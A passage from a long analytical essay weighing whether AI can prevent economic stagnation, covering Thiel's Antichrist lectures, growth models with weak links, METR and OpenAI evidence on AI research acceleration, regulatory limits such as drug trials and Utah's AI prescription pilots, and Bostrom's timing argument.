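Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, and took them to Paris and Rome early in 2026. In July he and Sam Wolfe published an essay on the subject in First Things, a journal for religious conservatives. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping powers. Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg appear as "legionnaires", who help build the system of control without knowing whom it will serve.

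By then Thiel had a more prominent target in Pope Leo XIV, who had published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May and had urged companies to build strong ethical guardrails into their models. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that Thiel, speaking at the Aspen Ideas Festival, accused the pope of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. According to *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* (Hale, 2026), Thiel attacked him again in Berlin in September.

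The charge that regulation would help China overtake the West doesn't fit easily with the fear that it would lead to a world state. Regulation can give China this advantage only if China ignores it, and an authority that China can ignore isn't a world state. Thiel could say that weak rules would help China and strong rules would create a world state, but then he needs to show that nothing in between is workable.

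Thiel gave four more lectures in Nashville that autumn. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026) reports that the organisers banned recording and that guards took even paper notebooks on the first night. Politico obtained recordings anyway. In them, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), Thiel says that Pope Leo and Barack Obama know AI is politically unpopular and want to exploit that, and that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

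The remark about popularity shows how much the politics had changed. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that when Andreessen published his manifesto, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was listening to his views and was about to host him at a forum on AI. Three years later, Thiel assumed that opposing AI wins support. By then Amodei, Altman and Musk had backed a slower pace, so accelerationists could no longer present the dispute as one between builders and regulators.

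Thiel told The Harvard Salient that Luddites, who want to destroy machines, are in some ways a healthy sign, because they appear when machines really are replacing people. By that test, the backlash against AI suggests that stagnation is ending. It also suggests that rapid progress produces ugly politics of its own, a point his interviewer had raised, citing the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Thiel replied that inequality in the United States rose much more during the slowdown than between 1945 and 1968. He acknowledged that this is a correlation, and many other things changed over the same period.

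### Objections to the speakers

Many of Thiel's critics focus more on why he believes this than on whether it is true. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his businesses. Palantir depends on light regulation of surveillance, and AI companies close to him benefit from permissive rules. Smiley goes further and suggests that Thiel's wealth, influence and tools for watching citizens make him a good candidate for the Antichrist. Andreessen could also be accused of self-interest, because his firm invests in AI companies. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* grants that Thiel shows real insight into stagnation but objects to how detached he is when discussing the fate of humanity.

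These are reasons to check the evidence such people select, but they can't show that progress hasn't slowed or that a world state would be reversible. Self-interest also doesn't explain some of Thiel's statements well. He was writing about stagnation more than a decade before the AI boom, and an investor who only wanted to promote AI would be unlikely to say that AI might not be enough. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere.

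### Objections to the argument

A more damaging complaint is that Thiel picks measures that suit him. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) objects that the future may differ from mid-century science fiction without being static. Concorde is a poor yardstick, since it carried few people and its retirement barely changed how fast most passengers travel. Thiel replies that critics may use any measure they like, whether plane speeds, cancer cures or income per person, as long as they can quantify it. He suspects that anyone who falls back on something like happiness secretly agrees with him. He dismisses such critics too quickly, because some real benefits, such as those of free software, are hard to measure.

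Thiel's favourite statistic holds up better than the one about Concorde. He says the world produces about 100 times as many PhDs as it did in the 1920s, so even if progress is as fast as it was then, the average scientist is 99 percent less productive. This overstates the fall if more of the researchers of the 1920s worked without doctorates, but Bloom and colleagues' more careful measurements imply a fall almost as steep. The evidence for some slowdown thus doesn't depend on the absence of flying cars. But it doesn't favour fear over Cowen's explanation, and Thiel's political conclusions depend on fear being the main cause.

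The religious language creates another difficulty. Lichtenberg argues that if people who regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss a particular regulation in good faith. Lonsdale, Thiel's friend and business partner, replies in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that people need to build intuitions about such dangers somewhere, and that biblical ideas deserve attention even from secular readers. Thiel and Wolfe also call their opponents naive, not wicked. But if the Antichrist's helpers are sincere, kind and worried about safety, then a safety researcher's sincerity can never count against the theory. People who warn about AI could even quote Thiel's own verse, 1 Thessalonians 5:3, against him, because in the usual reading "peace and safety" is what complacent people say just before disaster strikes.

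Thiel's involvement with Palantir raises an objection to his argument as well as to Thiel himself. A government that wants to control everyone needs to know what everyone is doing, and better surveillance and AI make that easier. Thiel has said that computers could give China "more powerful Leninist controls", with cameras that recognise faces everywhere. So faster progress might make a permanent tyranny more likely. When Douthat asked whether the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building, Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing.

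The Catholic Herald (2026) offers a better answer on Thiel's behalf. It argues that new technology keeps renewing the structures that divide power between states, so if fear stopped people from inventing, one power would eventually dominate. This may be true of some technologies, but gunpowder, which Thiel cites as an invention that changed politics, also helped kings batter down the castles of rival lords. Whether AI would spread power or concentrate it depends on who has the best systems and how quickly others can copy them, and we can't determine that from the history of technology in general.

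## Whether AI can restart the growth of knowledge

Premise 3 is that AI can prevent stagnation. If the world is running short of researchers, as Jones thinks, AI could supply them. Raising and training a human scientist takes more than twenty years, but a company with an AI system that can do research can run another copy whenever it has a spare computer.

### The research loop

Research done by AI has a feedback loop that human research mostly lacks. AI systems that do research find ways to make AI more efficient, so the same computers can run more of them. Their other discoveries raise incomes, which pay for more computers. The larger AI workforce then does more of both kinds of research.

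Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose a company's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers, who take a year to double AI's efficiency. The same computers can then run 2,000. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the larger team finishes it in nine months, and the doubling after that takes less than seven. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so the loop fades. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. (On paper, the accelerating case gets through infinitely many doublings in four years, so something the sum leaves out must eventually intervene.)

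In the equation for the growth of knowledge, this loop accelerates when λ is greater than β. If λ is 1, Moore's law easily meets that condition, because its β is only about 0.2. Productivity in general is far from meeting it, because its β is 3, which means each doubling takes eight times as much work as the one before. The loop could therefore accelerate inside computing and still fade in the wider economy, if better technology were the only thing adding AI researchers.

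But their owners can also buy more computers. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models this case. In an ordinary economy, doubling the machines without doubling the workers less than doubles output, so each round of investment adds less than the one before. If machines can do everything workers do, doubling the machines doubles output. Output is then A·K, where K is the stock of machines, and if society reinvests a fixed share *s* of output, that stock grows at the rate s·A. More machines also do more research, which raises A and makes the stock grow faster. Growth accelerates even when β is 3, because investment keeps adding the researchers that harder problems require.

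Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed a dozen arguments for and against AI causing explosive growth, which they define as about ten times the usual rate in today's frontier economies. For the United States that would be around 20 percent a year, enough to double the economy every four years. They think the odds of this happening by 2100 are about even, but warn against much confidence, partly because nobody has tested growth models under conditions so unlike the past. They also complain that sceptics rarely give numbers. Physical limits, for example, will eventually stop growth, but that fact is of little use without an estimate of how much growth the limits still allow.

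Premise 3 requires much less than an explosion. With a β of 3, the research workforce must double every 23 years to keep knowledge growing at 1 percent a year. Growth at that rate, about a tenth of the pace of Moore's law, would be enough if AI could do *all* the work of a researcher.

### Weak links

Suppose research consists of two equally important kinds of task, calculation and physical experiments, and output is the harmonic mean of the two:

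Y = 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If calculation and experiments both start at 1, output is 1. If AI makes calculation ten times as productive, output rises to about 1.8. If AI makes calculation unlimited, 1/X₁ falls to zero and output rises only to 2, because experiments still take as long as before.

If AI can do a fraction *f* of all tasks in unlimited quantity, output rises to 1/(1 − *f*) times its old level. Automating 90 percent of tasks would therefore raise output tenfold, and automating 99 percent would raise it a hundredfold. Each gain happens only once. After automating half the tasks, AI has to take over half of the remaining ones to double output again. If people get no better at the tasks left to them, output grows 2 percent a year when their share of tasks halves every 35 years. Explosive growth requires that share to halve about every four years.

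Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model around weak links and applied it to key sectors of the US economy. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

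Some results from their model support the sceptics. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4 percent adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. But in the fastest scenario Jones considers, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), calls even this too slow and predicts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones allows. So weak links don't settle the question by themselves, because someone who expects AI to take over the last few tasks by 2035 can accept the harmonic mean and still expect an explosion.

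The effect on growth also depends on the order in which AI takes over tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks people automate next are, on average, those with the highest labor costs. If AI takes over the tasks with low labor costs first, each round of automation adds less to growth.

Computers are the obvious precedent. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that each of us now has 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as people had in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which problems computers should work on. Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks of AI while they slow the benefits. AI has to master nearly every task before growth takes off, but someone who wants to bring down the financial system may only need AI that is very good at hacking. This is a problem for premise 5, because much of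 the added risk from acceleration could arrive years before most of the benefit.

### Thorstad's case against a singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a more ambitious claim, that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. Very fast growth usually flattens out, as population growth did after a famous 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

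One of Thorstad's reasons is that ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The remaining fish are hard to catch, even for a new kind of fisherman. This is right, but a high β already accounts for it, and the number of AI researchers could grow far faster than the number of scientists ever has. Thorstad also concedes that the problem may not be severe for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

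Thorstad makes a more specific criticism of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's model has intelligence heading towards infinity within 18 months, but it assumes that sustaining Moore's law took roughly constant effort, when the effort actually rose 18-fold. In the simple loop above, this correction makes little difference. Bostrom in effect assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, while the 18-fold rise means that each took about 15 percent more than the last. The loop would stop accelerating only if each doubling took twice as much work as the last.

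Thorstad's stronger argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. This is a serious obstacle to making machines ever more intelligent, but less of an obstacle to having more of them, because doubling the number of computers lets twice as many copies run even if none is more intelligent.

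The remaining objection is that growth depends on bottlenecks such as energy, mining and the construction of chip factories. Thorstad thinks nobody will make these thousands of times faster overnight, and Jones largely agrees. But knowledge can keep growing at 1 percent a year without such a speedup, so premise 3 could be true even if Thorstad is right about the singularity. His critique is a stronger objection to accelerationists who make the most ambitious promises and to people who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence, because both expect runaway growth.

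### What AI did for research in 2026

The clearest cases of AI adding to knowledge are in mathematics. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Milestone* page reports that an OpenAI model solved this 80-year-old problem in May 2026 and disproved a major conjecture in the process. In October OpenAI released many more results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

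These results make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof quickly. Most sciences have no comparably fast way to check results, so checking could limit progress as AI produces more candidate discoveries. Even a correct theorem may take decades to affect incomes, if it ever does.

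METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold rise every year. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could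 be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models do worse when the task calls for judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none good enough to use. The best model was still "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago every model was clearly below it. One reason models do worse on such tasks is that companies train them by rewarding success, which is difficult when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction. In terms of weak links, the time horizon mostly tracks X₁, the part of the work AI is already good at, while growth across the economy depends more on X₂.

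OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Because these tasks were real work, they are better evidence about research than a benchmark. But the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The researchers also still complained about the agents' research judgment.

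*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this kind of data with forecasts based on METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times those Google sees. Some of that gap might come from staff giving models tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat time horizons as a measure of how much of a job AI can do.

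OpenAI also counts how long its agents run. In October they ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. When OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays earlier in the year, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company hadn't shown a matching rise in scientific output.

### Is the loop already running?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study how much AI was speeding up its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suffers from heavy redaction, as Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public conclusion is that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR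 saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than expected. The second is less certain because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Growth in computing power hadn't accelerated, so extra labor should have made little difference if experiments were a very tight bottleneck. Davidson concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though computing power could still become a limit later.

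Under the harmonic mean, if labor and computing power mattered equally, unlimited labor could at most double the pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.7. That is below the ceiling of 2, although reaching 1.7 would take a nearly sixfold increase in research labor. The 2026 evidence therefore rules out some tighter bottlenecks, but not the one in the worked example. A pace of three or four times the old rate, without faster growth in computing power, would rule that one out too.

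Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human research team working without AI. If they are right, computing research could speed up enormously within a couple of years. But AI might still be unable to do the physical work in other sciences, and the rest of the economy might not speed up as much.

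### Two percent a year

US productivity is still growing at about 2 percent a year, close to the economy's growth rate over the past 150 years, even though the length of tasks AI can complete is rising tenfold a year. This might suggest that AI's abilities don't matter much in practice.

Productivity statistics show that AI hasn't transformed the whole economy yet, but they are nearly useless for testing whether it is about to. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, and doubling its speed would barely affect output until people had put the resulting systems to work. Discoveries in other fields take years to become products. If AI had already raised yearly growth from 1.8 to 2.1 percent, ordinary swings in the figures could easily hide the increase.

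Growth may also stay steady even if AI contributes a lot to it. If automation produced half of past growth, then without it growth would have slowed sharply as ideas became harder to find. AI could offset that slowdown over the next fifty years, preventing stagnation without a visible boom. Looking for an acceleration in growth is therefore too strict a test of premise 3.

Existing AI could delay stagnation even if no company ever trained a more capable model and everyone kept using the ones they have. In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Suppose the same became true of all research and the AI's share of the work became effectively free. Research effort would then be limited by the other 74 percent and would rise by about 35 percent. At a β of 3, that would sustain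 1 percent growth for another ten years. The ten years would become 23 if today's models could eventually take over half of research, and 77 if they could take over 90 percent.

These figures are rough, and the first assumes that AI becomes as useful in chemistry or medicine as it is in the field its makers know best. Still, they weaken the claim that stagnation is near. If they are roughly right, a pause on training more capable models would also do less harm, because the existing models would stay in use. Accelerationists can answer that ten or twenty extra years would only delay stagnation, and that today's models do worst at choosing what to study and judging the results. If those weaknesses are what limits research, running more copies of the same models won't fix them.

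## Whether AI can overcome regulatory and institutional limits

AI could relieve a shortage of ideas, but Thiel blames the slowdown on fear and regulation. A reactor needs a licence, a drug needs trials, and a power line may need the consent of every county it crosses. If steps like these determine how quickly new technology reaches people, AI won't restore growth on its own.

An institutional limit can hold up a task that AI already does well, because someone with legal authority has to allow it. This differs from weak links in production, which are mostly tasks that AI can't yet do well. Suppose inventors come up with 100 useful products a year and regulators can clear 20. If AI raises the number of inventions to 1,000, people still get 20 new products a year and the queue gets longer. Inventors could use AI to pick a better 20 to submit, but regulators would have to change how they work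 to clear more than 20.

### A drug that takes twelve years

A drug might need four years of discovery and eight years of trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole process takes 8.4 years instead of 12, which is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if discovery were instant, the eight years of trials would remain, and the process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

These figures describe the wait for one drug, not the number of drugs that become available each year. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, and there are enough patients, hospitals and reviewers to test them all at once, ten times as many will become available each year once the first trials are over. The wait matters most where each discovery builds on the results of the last trial. In 48 years, researchers could finish four such rounds if each took 12 years, or five and most of a sixth if each took 8.4 years.

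Much depends on whether testing can expand. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) assumes that it won't expand quickly. He argues that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit becomes the rate at which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs.

### Amodei's optimism

The best-known case for expecting faster progress is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists five limits on what it could do. Experiments on cells and animals take time, however clever the experimenter. Intelligence can't replace data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and the laws of physics rule some things out. Finally, people impose limits through laws on clinical trials, habits they won't change and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's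 examples of these human limits include nuclear power and supersonic flight, which are also two of Thiel's favourite examples.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back a lot at first, then less as AI finds ways around most of them. In biology, the result would be 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries drive most of the field's progress, and that scientists often could have made them earlier. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Amodei treats such delays as a sign that ingenuity was scarce. But the mRNA vaccine, another of Amodei's examples, was delayed for years because the scientific community wouldn't support the work. AI would help there only if it made research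 cheap enough to proceed without a committee's backing.

Amodei also thinks that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, so a very effective drug can be tested in a much smaller trial. COVID vaccines took nine months, and Amodei assumes that future drugs will take about a year. In the worked example, cutting the trials to one year would reduce the total to 1.4 years, more than eight times faster than today. If trials still took eight years, only one round of drugs could reach patients within Amodei's ten years. The forecast therefore depends on much faster trials as well as much faster discovery.

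The vaccines had favourable conditions, though. The virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare, and governments paid for factories in advance. A trial of an anti-ageing drug may take decades to show who stays healthy. Amodei recognises this, and hopes researchers will find biological markers that show early on whether such a drug is working.

### Cowen's case for slow adoption

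Cowen is as optimistic about the models as many of the people who build them, but he expects much less growth than they do. One reason is the cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in some sectors, their products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their money on sectors that improve slowly, such as government and education. Suppose the fast sectors improve by 6 percent a year and the slow ones don't improve at all. If the fast sectors make up 30 percent of the economy, overall growth is 1.8 percent. If their share shrinks to 10 percent, growth falls to 0.6 percent, even though the fast sectors are improving as quickly as before.

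Cowen also argues that in some kinds of teamwork the worst performer limits how well the whole team does. When AI systems work with people, the worst performers will soon be the people, and making the AI even more intelligent will do little for the team. A company can rearrange the work so that the AI doesn't have to wait for anyone, except where the law requires a licensed person to sign.

Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. A 2026 keynote, summarised in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), gives the same estimate, a rise from about 2 percent to 2.5. After fifty years of this extra growth, people would be about 28 percent richer than without it.

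That is tiny by Silicon Valley's standards, but it might be enough for premise 3. With a constant number of researchers and a β of 3, growth in 2100 would be about 0.3 percent a year. An extra half point would raise it to 0.8 percent, and incomes would double in under 90 years instead of about 230. (Cowen was thinking of the coming decades, and the boost might not last that long.)

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to Cowen that a farmer in 2000 BC could have pointed to bottlenecks and dismissed the idea of 2 percent growth after an industrial revolution. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time. That is a fair answer about timing, but it implies that bottlenecks are eventually overcome, and premise 3 doesn't set a deadline. The same is true of the prediction by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the subject of *Lab vs.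 Life*, that AI will take decades to transform the economy. A technology that takes forty years to spread, as electricity arguably did, can still prevent a stagnation that would set in over a century.

### What companies have done so far

Almost 90 percent of companies use AI but only 6 percent see results, according to Gordon (2026) in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, an article featuring an adviser to the investment firm KKR. The article attributes the gap to the way companies are organised. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a company can count as a user when a few employees have tried a chatbot. Pethokoukis (2026) also writes in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* that businesses are still working out how to make AI productive, as happened with earlier technologies. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey warns that new technology doesn't necessarily raise productivity,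 as Partridge (2026) reports in *Carl Benedikt Frey*.

Regulators don't stop companies from reorganising, so these figures are weak evidence that rules hold growth back. They show that organisations change slowly even when they are free to change. Competition should gradually fix this, as companies that learn to use AI take customers from those that don't. Public agencies and universities face much less of this pressure. Cowen says that sitting through a Faculty Senate meeting would convince an AI enthusiast that such places will adopt AI slowly.

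Most AI experts don't expect a quick transformation either. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them in spring 2026, roughly four in five expected the world to be little different by late 2030. Economists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) gave much the same answer. But people can hold that view and still think AI will prevent stagnation later in the century.

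### Ways to loosen the limits

AI might predict more accurately which drugs will work. A company needs no one's permission to use such predictions when choosing which drugs to test. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and better selection raises that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successful drugs. Replacing part of a trial with a simulation is harder, because regulators would have to accept a prediction as evidence. They can find out whether a simulation is reliable only by comparing it with many real trials, so simulation would save little time for the first drugs. Doctors and insurers would also have to trust the results, and one prominent failure could delay the method's adoption by years.

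Paperwork is easier for AI to speed up. AI can draft a permit application in an afternoon, and Amodei suggests that it could guide people through confusing government rules. Applicants don't need anyone's consent to use it in these ways. But agencies would have to agree before AI could review the applications, and legislators might have to change laws that require an official's judgment. Even then, much of the delay comes from things other than reading and writing, such as a fixed 60-day period for public comment.

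Faster discovery could also make other delays harder to defend. Trials account for two-thirds of the wait in the drug example, but would account for 95 percent of it after a tenfold speedup in discovery, and patients would know what to blame. Sankar (2026), in *A Looming AI Dark Age?*, argues that AI is exposing broken institutions while there is still time to fix them. But voters and legislators would have to act on what they see, and their record is mixed. Amodei observes that people usually end up adopting a technology when each person can choose for themselves, and that the technologies held back most, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Public pressure should therefore work better for a cancer drug than for a reactor, because a reactor's benefits are spread across millions of people while the nuisance falls on its neighbours.

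AI might also give governments better advice. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and Amodei thinks that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat that record in poor countries. But governments would have to follow the advice, and Amodei doubts that they will, or should, hand economic policy over to AI. Good advice is most useful to officials who don't know what to do, and less so when an official takes bribes for permits or when the people who would lose from a reform can block it. AI could perhaps design a deal to compensate them, but they would still have to trust the government to honor it. Amodei is therefore less confident about economic growth than about medicine. The economic historian and Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr also worries less about AI than about the social and political institutions around it, according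 to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*.

### Competition between jurisdictions

If one government refuses, another might agree. Amodei suggests creating new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy, and Utah has already tried something similar with prescriptions. In 2024 its legislature set up an AI office that can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI under supervision. In January 2026 the office let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. To do so, the state made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth, among others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

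The AI is not allowed to start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, clinicians check a random sample.

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the program only after it went live, and argued that every refill requires clinical judgment. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) later backed the board.

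The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The pilot continued for reasons that had little to do with how well the AI performed, and it would probably have stopped there if Utah law had given the board a veto.

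About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Putting safety first is sensible, but it delays the evidence most likely to persuade sceptics. As long as a physician has to approve every renewal, the AI can do little about a shortage of physicians.

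In October, Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue *first* prescriptions, though only for creams and other topical treatments for non-severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In a second stage of 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations.

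Utah went from renewals to new prescriptions in nine months, which is quick by medical standards, but it can waive only its own rules. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla system might count as a medical device under federal law and need FDA review. Utah also cannot approve new drugs, so its experiment does not shorten the eight years of trials.

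For competition to achieve more, other governments have to copy what works. Between countries, the obstacle is that other countries defer to American agencies, which Thiel complains about. A small country could offer fast trials, but a company that wants to sell its drug in the United States still needs the FDA to accept the results. A scandal in a permissive jurisdiction could also make stricter ones more cautious.

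### More objections and more rules

AI that helps applicants can also help their opponents. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 objections a year and spends a day on each. If AI cuts that time to a tenth of a day, but people use AI to file twenty times as many objections, the agency's workload doubles from 1,000 days to 2,000.

Opponents also have an advantage when a project needs many approvals, since they have to win only once. A project that needs ten separate approvals, each with a 95 percent chance, gets all ten about 60 percent of the time. If better-argued objections lower each chance to 90 percent, that falls to about 35 percent. Legislators might also add requirements, such as a 5,000-page safety report, that few would impose on human engineers but that seem more reasonable when a machine can do the work overnight.

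Agencies could respond by using AI to group duplicate objections, which is fairly easy. They could also limit who may object, but that is a legal reform, and people who want to keep their right to object would fight it.

A backlash against AI could make all of this worse. Conti (2026) writes in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* that recent polls show Americans' attitudes to AI mostly range "from ambivalence to horror". Legislators could respond by reserving more work for licensed people, including work that AI does well. If rapid progress increases the hostility, faster development could reduce the amount of useful work AI is allowed to do, even if no rules restrict development itself.

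### Reform without faster AI

Premise 3 therefore needs a condition. AI can prevent stagnation if institutions let enough of its discoveries through, and most ways of getting institutions to do that require the consent of people who have often refused it. A skeptic of acceleration can reply that if the obstacle is permission, people should reform the institutions directly. Halving the eight years of trials, without AI, would cut the drug's development time from 12 years to 8, slightly better than making discovery ten times faster. Doing both would cut it to 4.4 years, making development about 2.7 times as fast.

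Whether reform alone could end stagnation depends on what causes the stagnation. If Thiel is right that fear and regulation are the cause, reform could be enough, and premise 1 would also be wrong, because growth could continue without transformative AI. If Jones is right that ideas are getting harder to find and researchers will run short, reform would bring only a temporary gain.

Accelerationists can answer that reformers have failed for fifty years to fix these institutions. But that failure also weakens the accelerationists' own case, because AI's discoveries would have to pass through the same institutions. The speed of AI research also matters less where approvals are the bottleneck. If 100 products are already waiting and regulators clear 20 a year, inventors could stop work for five years without reducing the number of products approved in that time.

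## What delay costs people alive today

If advanced AI could cure the diseases of old age, and regulators let patients have the cures, tens of millions more people would die for each year of delay. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long people alive today should be willing to wait if all they want is a long and good life for themselves.

In 2003 Bostrom argued from an impersonal view that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. In his new paper he takes a person-affecting view and mostly favours short delays. He rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy, while people who refuse superintelligence still die, usually within a few decades. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous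 operation, who may die during surgery but may also die waiting for a better surgeon.

### Launch now or never

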